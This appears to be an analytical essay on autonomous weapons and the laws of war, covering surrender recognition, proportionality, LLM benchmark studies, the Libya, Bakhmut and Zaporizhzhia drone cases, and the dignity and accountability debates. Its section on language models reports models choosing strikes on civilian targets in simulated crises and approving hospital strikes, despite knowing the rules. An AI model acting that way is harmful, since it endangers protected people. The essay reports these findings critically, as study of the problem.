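The laws of war protect people who clearly show that they want to surrender, but there is no single way to show it. Most people whom the law protects carry no emblem, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, so an autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrendering, wounded or unarmed person from their condition and behaviour. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) argued that such problems range from easy to difficult but are not impossible. Its example is a standard image-recognition program that finds the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is easier than recognising surrender in a conscript's half-raised arms, because people paint a red cross so that others will see it.

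Arkin's procedure requires the machine to hold fire if a target has surrendered or is wounded, and to call friendly forces to take a prisoner. Another component still has to recognize the surrender, and a weapon far behind enemy lines has no friendly forces to call. Many weapons cannot recognize surrender at all. The Harpy, for example, detects radar but cannot see the crew beside it waving a sheet to surrender.

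Defenders of these weapons can rightly answer that an artillery crew 20 kilometres away cannot see a white flag either, and nobody thinks artillery unlawful for that reason. An autonomous weapon used at long range against guns or radars may therefore be no worse than what it replaces. The argument does not apply to a weapon that attacks individual soldiers at close range, where a person in its place would have seen their raised hands.

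A machine's ability to wait matters more with wounded fighters. A man who lies still behind a wall may be dead, dying, asleep or taking aim. Human soldiers get this wrong too, and waiting to find out is often too dangerous for them. A machine can wait, but the armed forces that own it may not let it, because they also want autonomy for speed. If the motionless man is armed, he may shoot somebody while the weapon watches him.

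Civilians who take part in the fighting are even harder for a machine to identify. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Noel Sharkey objects that even a machine that could tell civilians from uniformed troops would fail in current wars, where fighters often wear no uniform. He also forecast that the next fifty years might bring some limited visual discrimination in narrow settings, and image recognition passed that mark long ago. But his objection does not depend on poor image recognition. A goatherd and a guerrilla who both carry rifles may look the same in a perfect photograph, because they differ in what they are about to do and why.

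A machine could also infer who is a fighter from patterns in people's movements, telephone records or associates. But fighters are usually rare in the population, so, as in the example of the 1,000 vehicles, many of the people it identified could be civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. An engineer could express this rule as a very high threshold for identifying someone as a fighter. The protocol gives no number, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much and accept that the weapon will let most fighters go.

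In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey calls for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by "free-ranging robots". This is narrower than a ban on everything that picks a target, and sensibly so, because the hard cases described above arise when a weapon moves among people and hardly ever when a ship's gun fires at a missile.

### Weighing harm to civilians

Sharkey (2009) argues in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that robots not only discriminate poorly between civilians and combatants but also cannot ensure that the military advantage of an attack outweighs the civilian casualties. The damage estimator in effect answers half of this second objection, by predicting the casualties. Armed forces already calculate how many people a blast will hurt, and a computer may well do this faster and more consistently than a tired officer, provided that it has accurate data on who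 is in the building.

However, the search for the least harmful weapon and direction belongs to the duty of precautions. Proportionality comes afterwards and depends on the military advantage, which no sensor can detect because it depends on the plan. A bridge may be worth a great deal tonight, when an enemy division is about to cross it, and nothing tomorrow, once the division has crossed.

Before launch, someone enters the advantage into the governor as a number, and the table sets how much harm that number justifies. So a person judges proportionality in advance, for a whole class of attacks, and the machine only applies the result. Supporters can fairly say this is right, since the duty falls on people. But the judgement may go out of date. If the ammunition trucks turn out to be empty and on their way home, the governor still uses a necessity of 2. The programmers could make the aircraft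 call its commander whenever the facts differ from what she assumed, but then she needs a working radio link and time to answer, and the weapon no longer chooses targets alone.

### What happens when language models take the test

Since about 2022, large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, have been a new candidate for the legal half of the work. Given a rule of engagement and a description of a village, they can generate an explanation of how the rule applies there, which Arkin's governor could not do. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the United States used such models to identify and prioritise targets in its war with Iran. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well the models apply the law, and their results seem to conflict because they gave the models different tasks.

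In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models know the rules. They used three language models to turn clauses from American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, which they checked by hand. The 20 models in their results answered between 81.1% and 95.4% of the questions correctly. Guessing among the three options would give about a third.

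High marks on these questions show that a model has learned the manual. One question is about the financial disclosures of senior officers. Another describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and would bring a "significant" military advantage, and the model has to identify the main constraint. The right answer restates the duties of proportionality and precautions. The model doesn't have to judge whether 15 deaths are excessive, which is what a commander would need to know, and no answer key could settle that.

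Refusing unlawful requests is a different skill, which *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested with 322 requests that openly violate rules of customary humanitarian law, such as asking how to disguise soldiers as civilians. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 refused between 88.8% and 100% of them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes this result as encouraging but fragile, since the requests were blatant and came one at a time. When a staff officer is about to break the law by mistake, the request will not be openly unlawful.

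For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models made the decisions. In each crisis, one model played all six invented countries over 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Google's Gemini 2.5 chose at least one strike on a civilian target in about one-sixth of its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about one-third and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in about two-thirds. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure from past conflicts, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

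These numbers are not a forecast. The models were playing governments, the casualty figures were rough, and no sensible planning tool would list "refugee camp" as an option. But the models did not have to recognise a refugee camp, since the menu named it, and some still chose it or something like it.

All three of these tests included GPT-4o. It answered 95.4% of the questions about doctrine correctly and refused 98.8% of the openly unlawful requests, but still attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulated wars. The tests may have used slightly different versions of the model, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Knowing the rules, and even regularly refusing to discuss breaking them, did not reliably keep the model from breaking them once it was pursuing another goal, so a test of knowledge is poor evidence of how a weapon will behave.

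*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of the studies. It uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and legal problems added, such as human shields and military targets next to protected sites. Nine models each had to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and the study measured how often the recommendations complied with the constraints that applied.

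| Type of model | Compliance with legal constraints |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85.0% to 92.0% |
| Large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that mentioned a constraint generally complied with it, so the usual failure was not identifying the constraint. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without indicating that hospitals are protected.

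The gap between large and small models matters a great deal for autonomous weapons, because the large ones run in data centres and a weapon that needs autonomy because its radio link is jammed can use only a model small enough to carry. Even on a good laptop, the small models took about 30 seconds to make each decision. When Li and colleagues compressed them to save memory, they became faster but much worse, and the compliance of one fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

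The exact figures may be unreliable, because language models did the marking, and three of the nine models tested, including the top scorer, were also judges. The checklists reduce the room for favouritism but don't remove it. The study dates from January and February 2026, and newer models, including small ones, would probably do better. But the best models' remaining errors were mostly about proportionality in complicated cases, where the checklist records what three experts thought, so a score of 100% would mean that a model had learned to agree with those experts.

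*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) rejects language-model agents for lethal use in the foreseeable future because they interpret situations in place of people. This conclusion depends on the premise that lethal decisions require human judgement suited to the context. For anyone who does not share that premise, it matters how the machines compare with people, and there is little evidence on this. None of these four studies gave the same scenarios to officers, so a compliance rate of 92% might be better or worse than that of a tired brigade staff.

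The *ASIMOV* programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, is meant to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the work. Adherence to the commander's intent will be a key measure. That is a reasonable requirement for a weapon, but obeying a commander can mean breaking the law, and a single score for obedience and lawfulness would hide such cases.

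Evidence from actual wars does not yet settle the comparison between humans and machines. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters of military AI promise better compliance with the law. Shoker and Dorsey counter such promises by citing Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. They also call the public evidence that AI reduces casualties poor. The count weakens any claim that precise targeting spares civilians, but it can't show that the software increased the deaths, because nobody knows how many people the same campaign would have killed without it. To find out whether Arkin was right, an armed force would have to test human crews and machines on the same recorded scenes, including some with surrendering or wounded people, and publish the mistakes of both.

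## What weapons have done when no person chose the target

Mines have sunk ships that nobody picked out beforehand, and naval guns have fired at missiles automatically for decades. The newer claim is that weapons with cameras and trained models have chosen targets on land and killed people. Three cases come up often: Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, and a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Judging each case requires knowing what people set the weapon to attack, what it hit, and whether anyone was steering it. Steering is the hardest to establish, because a drone can leave the same crater with or without a pilot.

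### Libya, 2020

The Libyan case rests on a few lines in a 548-page report that a UN panel of experts published in March 2021. The lines drew little attention until New Scientist reported on them about two months later. The panel wrote that Turkish-made drones "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" (quoted in Newshub, *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts*, 2021). The drone is usually identified as the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter, and the people under attack were retreating soldiers of the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar.

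The quoted words describe what the drones could do, although people have cited the incident as the first time a machine hunted down human beings on its own. The drones would have had that capability even if an operator had flown every one of them by hand. Newshub also noted that it was unclear whether they had killed anyone. Libya is therefore evidence that somebody took such a weapon to war, but poor evidence that it ever selected a target there.

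### Near Bakhmut, 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area at a press event hosted by his country's embassy. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported his account on 10 June, two years after the test. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what the makers called "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024.

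The target profile was apparently unrestricted. Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, the drones did not distinguish riflemen from medics or the wounded, and the attack could be lawful only if the people who chose the area knew that nobody protected by the laws of war was in it.

By this account, the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video, so nobody could steer them or see what they did. Niles recounts in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company later sent piloted drones to look, and they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. But artillery and piloted drones were killing people on that front every day, so the bodies do not establish that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy's tally, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", accounts for perhaps three of the ten drones. The rest may have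 hit the same truck, a tree, or nothing.

The Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions. Officials at the press event said that people make the final decision in attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets autonomously in the last stage of an attack, although the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to loosen the ban. A man who sells drones has a reason to boast about them, but less reason to invent something that his government says it does not allow, so the test probably took place. Its results are much less certain, and *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) was right to add "if true" to its account.

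One academic who commented on the test concluded that it must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, presumably because it was not repeated. That may be right, but an army may also abandon an experiment because it breaks a rule or because the drones cost too much, and Kokhanovskyy gave no figures that would show which explanation is correct.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that normally has a pilot. The New York Times investigated the attack and published its findings on 24 August. According to the summary in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled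 drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that petrol station and left it to find its final target there, using software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building in its way and never reached the tanks.

The three people were sheltering close to the wall that the drone hit, as Staples (2026) describes in *The AI drone that killed on its own*. The software did not select them or mistake them for soldiers. The drone's steering failed, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall, whereas most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns recognition. People nearby would have been in danger even if everything had worked, because the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Before the drone took off, people had already made the choice that endangered civilians.

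The "fully autonomous" label in Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is open to argument. Russia could say that its operators had selected the target, the petrol station, and that the drone only chose which part of it to hit. Other weapons already do something similar. The software of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, reportedly aims at the weak points of a vehicle, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Diplomats in Geneva had left room for this defence in June, when their draft excluded weapons whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets".

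*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is half right, because they also selected an address. As with the drone that loses its marked vehicle behind a barn, whether a person chose the target depends on what the software allowed, in this case whether the drone could have attacked a gas lorry across the road if there had been no tanks at the station.

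### What the wreckage can prove

The case that the fatal drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who examined its remains and those of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their findings. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator to control them. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so the experts could view stored pictures of the terrain and read code which, they said, showed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

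Some of these findings are stronger than others. Radio silence rules out an ordinary radio pilot, but a pilot can also steer a drone through a long glass fibre that unrolls behind it. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya that would emit no radio signal. Someone with only a radio receiver could not tell such a drone from an AI-guided one. Investigators who have the wreck can, because a fibre-optic drone needs an attachment point for the fibre and equipment to send video through it.

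Even if nobody was steering, the drone did not necessarily choose its target. A cruise missile has no pilot either, and can navigate to a fixed point by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The terrain images in the Molniya may have served the same purpose, which would explain how it stayed on course but not what it did at the end.

The computer is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than the headlines implied. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts included its Jetson Orin, a civilian product for robots and computer vision, but that doesn't establish what the module was doing. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, and an analyst quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes its job in a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, as "terminal targeting", like a warhead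 that guides itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. The code is surely better proof, because a list of objects to attack shows what somebody meant a recognition model to do, while the computer shows only that a drone could run one.

The code is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so readers depend on what one side in the war says about that drone.

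Still, the Ukrainian account fits what was known before the attack. Investigators had already found a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Levytska (2026), *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reports that Beskrestnov wrote on 3 July, three days before the attack, that Russia was using the autonomous version there. Ukraine is unlikely to have made up the type of weapon in advance. The account is therefore probably correct, though there is some doubt about how freely the drone could choose.

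Future cases may be harder to prove. One Molniya that Ukraine brought down had a second detonation circuit to destroy the drone if someone opened its cover, and the next computer found may well be encrypted. The module recovered in Zaporizhzhia was readable, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in arguing that nobody can verify, even afterwards, what drones saw or targeted when they flew behind enemy lines under jamming. But it was the side under attack that had that evidence. The side that launches a one-way drone normally gets nothing back, so it cannot learn from the wreck why its weapon went wrong.

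### How far autonomy had spread in Ukraine by late 2026

Both armies use machine vision on a large scale, but mainly for final guidance onto a target a pilot has already chosen. As far as public reports show, weapons that choose their targets without a person were still in combat trials in the summer of 2026.

| Weapon | What the machine reportedly does | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet (Russia) | Guides itself on the final approach to a target chosen by a person | An interview with an operator |
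| Shahed MS001 (Russia) | Guides itself at the end, or chooses targets; accounts conflict | Ukrainian officials and recovered debris |
| V2U (Russia) | Navigates, selects targets and flies in groups | Missing communication parts and behaviour in combat |
| Molniya with AI (Russia) | Flies to a chosen place and picks an object there | Wreckage, code and radio silence |
| Drones on trial in Crimea (Ukraine) | Select targets independently | A statement by a former defence minister |

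The V2U is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in regular use. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. This seems slightly at odds with Bondar's statement that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. Both can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or deaths that nobody could firmly attribute to autonomous targeting.

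Claims about the Shahed show how unreliable the vocabulary is. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, called the MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target and strikes without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine's defence ministry, after analysing debris from June 2025, more cautiously described an AI-guided drone that a person could operate remotely, according to SOFX's *Drone Debris Found in Ukraine Confirms Russia’s Use of AI-Enhanced Iranian Shahed* (2025). A drone may have both abilities, but a year later Beskrestnov still described full automation of the Shahed as "only a matter of time" in an interview reported in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), which makes the general's description look premature.

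Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate their weapons' autonomy. After reports credited the Lancet's maker with hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked human-controlled, so the Lancet may have been less autonomous than its reputation suggested. An army accused of an unlawful killing would be tempted to claim instead that a person had chosen the target.

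Even the scale of the Molniya's use is uncertain. Beskrestnov wrote of deployment "en masse", yet the same news report described autonomous target selection as in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Euromaidan Press puts Russian launches of Molniyas towards Zaporizhzhia at up to ten a day, apparently counting all versions. If so, "en masse" could mean a few autonomous drones a day in one region. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country's armed forces are testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those trials were publicly known by late August.

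Jamming continues to create pressure to make drones more autonomous. Cheap jammers have let both sides stop piloted drones without using an interceptor on each one, but Ukraine has had to shoot down the autonomous Molniyas.

### Why three cases cannot give an error rate

The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cases make it likely that armed forces have sent out weapons to find their own targets and that people have died as a result. The Zaporizhzhia case also shows a fault that a recognition test would not detect, because a drone can identify propane tanks perfectly and still fly into a building.

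Published information is not enough to calculate how often this happens. An error rate requires a count of all launches, including drones that hit the right target and drones that crashed, and neither army publishes one. The cases that become public are unlikely to be representative. The July attack came to light because it killed civilians in a city where investigators could collect the debris, and the Bakhmut test because a manufacturer talked about it two years later. If a drone kills a soldier in a wood and no one films it, the case will probably never be recorded.

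The cases also cannot show whether people would have done better. Russian drones hit other petrol stations that summer, including one in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region on 1 July. Investigators could begin to compare attacks with and without pilots if they knew which of those drones had pilots, how many people were nearby and how often each kind missed. The comparison would still be skewed, because armies have most reason to send drones without pilots where jamming is heaviest. A piloted Molniya sent to the same petrol station might have lost its signal on the way, so some of these attacks may not have happened without a machine choosing the target.

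## Whether killing should be left to machines at all, and who is responsible

If an autonomous weapon recognised surrender as often as good infantry soldiers did in the same test scenes, and killed no more civilians by mistake, objections about accuracy would no longer apply. Russell, who supports a ban, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental targeting. Engineers may one day correct a machine's errors, so anyone who wants a permanent limit needs a reason that doesn't depend on those errors.

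### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council in 2013 whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill. If it is, he argued, no amount of technical competence can excuse it. In his view, a decision to kill requires someone who is mortal, knows what death is, and can pause to consider whether this particular death is necessary. A machine only registers that some measurements match a profile. Heyns thought killing people this way treats them as objects and wrongs an enemy soldier as much as a civilian.

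The philosopher Peter Asaro argues from the human right not to be killed arbitrarily. He holds that a killing is arbitrary unless someone with the authority to order it has considered the reasons for and against it, by weighing the evidence, the rival interpretations and the value of the victim's life. A machine produces an answer without considering any reasons, so in his view a killing based on its output alone is arbitrary, even if a careful officer would have ordered the same one. Asaro makes a similar point about courts. A defendant convicted by a computer program could complain that nobody had heard the case, however often the program was right.

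If a machine could distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people can, Asaro would have it advise the person who decides whether to attack. That person can use the advice only while they have a communications link to the weapon, and armed forces want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working when the link fails.

The weak point in Asaro's argument is the word "considered". A soldier who returns fire within a second has hardly thought about it, yet few people would call the killing arbitrary. Asaro could reply that the soldier could have held back. But he concedes that a badly trained person who approves targets on a screen under time pressure may be no better than an automaton, and he thinks it unethical to design such a job. Some attacks would therefore fail his standard even though a person formally approved them.

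Critics of both men reply that a bomb understands nothing either. This is easy to answer when a crew aims the bomb, because they have decided to attack a particular building and the people inside it. Artillery is a harder case. Gunners who shell a wood because enemy soldiers are in it have no particular person in mind, and may kill a man who was about to surrender. They have considered a place and a moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon has considered a category of target, an area and a period. If the area is that one wood and the period is ten minutes, the user has considered nearly everything the gunners have. If the area is a whole district and the period is a week, the user cannot have given much thought to anyone there. The dignity argument survives the critics' reply but becomes a matter of degree, so it supports limits on area and time at least as well as it supports a ban.

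Mines are an awkward example for defenders of autonomous weapons. They kill without anyone considering the victim, but most states have renounced anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, which several of Russia's neighbours have recently left. States renounced them chiefly because mines go on maiming civilians for years after a war, so the treaty isn't a precedent for the dignity argument either.

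Paulo Santos, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2015 debate *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, considers the differences between an autonomous weapon and a cruise missile "more technical than ethical or moral", since soldiers who once aimed at a person now aim at something like a video game. He adds, correctly, that human control did not prevent Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This shows that human judgement does not guarantee a decent decision, but Heyns and Asaro claim only that a decent decision requires it. Santos is a pacifist, and his argument is more an objection to killing from a distance in general than a defence of autonomous weapons.

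The hardest question for the dignity argument is how many extra deaths it can justify. If the machine and the soldiers perform equally well, keeping people in charge causes no extra civilian deaths, and even a modest argument for it may be enough. But if soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake where the machine would kill six, Heyns's position implies that the soldiers should still carry out the attack. The four extra victims would probably have preferred the machine, and it is unclear whose dignity their deaths would protect.

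The argument is more persuasive against weapons that classify people as enemies than against weapons that target tanks. A tank's crew may also die without anyone having thought about them, but nobody has reduced them to a profile of what an enemy looks like. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, starts from the general principle in its title but calls specifically for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

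### The Martens clause and public opinion

The laws of war allow for moral objections through the Martens clause, which applies where no treaty covers the case. It is named after Fyodor Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at The Hague in 1899. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) repeated the clause in its draft of December 2025, under which civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

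Lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause adds. Some read it to mean only that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. Others think it makes any weapon that offends humanity or the public conscience unlawful, even if the weapon complies with every other rule. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it. A court is therefore unlikely to derive a ban on autonomous weapons from it. The clause is more useful as a reason for governments to write a ban.

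If the public conscience matters, we need evidence of what it is. An Ipsos poll, published in early 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war, while 21% supported it and 18% were unsure. Russell cites the 61% as favouring a ban, but the poll asked how people felt about the use of the weapons, not whether to ban them. Before asking, Ipsos told people that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, which, unlike current drones, select and attack targets without human intervention. About two-thirds of the opponents chose as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half chose that the weapons would be unaccountable.

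The question mentions "moral implications" before asking for an opinion, which may have nudged people towards opposition. It also does not distinguish a gun that shoots down missiles from a drone that hunts people, and it offers no alternative for comparison. When the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans in 2013 how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war, 55% were opposed and 26% in favour. In an experiment published in 2016, Horowitz showed that Americans became more favourable when he told them that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. Most people evidently dislike the idea, but some would accept it if they thought an enemy was ahead. All these surveys predate the reported deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia.

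Opposition from people with a professional interest in weapons may be better evidence of conscience than a poll. Russell cites Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, who in 2016 called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate decisions to kill. He also cites General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, who told Congress a year later that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of such decisions. The UN and the Red Cross have taken the same side. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported their joint appeal in August with the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". But governments that oppose a ban also claim to act for their citizens, and the clause contains no method for deciding whose conscience counts.

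### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

Just over half of the opponents in the Ipsos poll were worried about accountability, which is also the subject of Sparrow's argument of 2007. He starts from the principle that a war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have plainly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take up too many troops. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

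1. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose the wrong target, in which case whoever used it anyway accepted the risk. The more it learns for itself, the less they could have predicted. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commander sent the aircraft, but the order did not determine whom it attacked. If the choice was really the aircraft's own, it is unfair to punish the officer for it.
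3. The machine made the choice, but holding it responsible would require being able to punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine does not.

Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to send such a weapon to war because nobody can be held responsible for what it does. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for adults to control completely but cannot fairly be blamed.

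Many military lawyers reply that commanders answer for what they deploy. An officer who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and sends it into a town is responsible for that decision, whatever the weapon then does. If the weapon is predictable, the officer could foresee the result and is responsible for it too. Russell reports a similar reply from supporters of these weapons, who see no gap between criminal intent and criminal negligence by whoever launched the attack.

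This reply covers most real weapons. The Harpy and the AI-guided Molniya do not act for reasons of their own, and their makers can measure how often they go wrong. Sparrow's argument is strongest against a machine that forms its own plans, which is closer to a language-model agent than to anything armies are known to have fielded. But a careful commander could still use a well-tested weapon that kills someone wrongfully in a way nobody could have foreseen. Simpson and Müller would accept some such deaths without blaming anyone, as people do when a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm, provided somebody was responsible for keeping the risk tolerable.

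The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens would instead let a person of sufficiently high rank agree, before the weapon is used, to answer for whatever it does. Arkin's "responsibility advisor" builds a similar idea into software. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control, even if they volunteered. The arrangement would do some good if the person who accepts responsibility can also refuse to deploy the weapon, since a general whose career depends on it will question the tests more closely. If a junior officer has to accept responsibility and cannot refuse to deploy the weapon, the arrangement only provides a scapegoat.

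A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. No one has to prove what any individual intended. In principle, this fills much of the gap in responsibility, but victims can seldom take a foreign state to court, and compensation paid by the state does little to deter the officer who launched the weapon.

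### Why prosecutors would struggle to prove intent

Calling a commander responsible is not enough to convict the commander of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. To prove the crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor must show that the accused deliberately directed an attack against them.

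If an officer sends a weapon to find and attack missile launchers, and it destroys a milk tanker nobody knew was there, then nobody intended to attack the tanker. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution for deaths that were unforeseeable when the weapon was launched. The July strike on Zaporizhzhia may be easier to prosecute, because the operators had reportedly chosen the petrol station. If it was a civilian object, a prosecutor could charge them with directing an attack at it.

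A prosecutor in the tanker case might argue recklessness, meaning that the officer knew the risk and took it anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court has generally read its own statute more strictly. The number of weapons may matter. If tests show that each one has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, an officer who launches one can honestly expect it not to. If an officer launches 100, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, assuming that the errors are independent. That officer could hardly deny knowing that it would happen. No court has yet had to decide the question, but the defence would answer that the officer knew only of mistakes, and that the law tolerates some accidental harm to civilians.

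Commanders can also be liable for crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing. That rule does not extend to machines, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one.

Human crews often escape prosecution for the same reason, a lack of intent. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them, because its investigators concluded that the crew had not known it was a hospital. Autonomy therefore mostly widens an existing gap in accountability. Investigators could ask the Kunduz crew what they had seen and why they fired, whereas a one-way drone destroys most of the evidence when it explodes.

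### What the 2026 elements provide

The expert group had to say something about responsibility, because almost every delegation wanted to rule out the excuse that the machine did it. The December draft of the elements provides that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and applies this to the weapon's whole life cycle. Its more specific provisions differ in strength:

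| Subject | What the December 2025 draft asks of states |
|---|---|
| Individuals | They *must* ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command |
| Operators | They *should* provide understandable controls, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Violations | They *must* take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them |
| Incidents | They *must* have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on possible violations |

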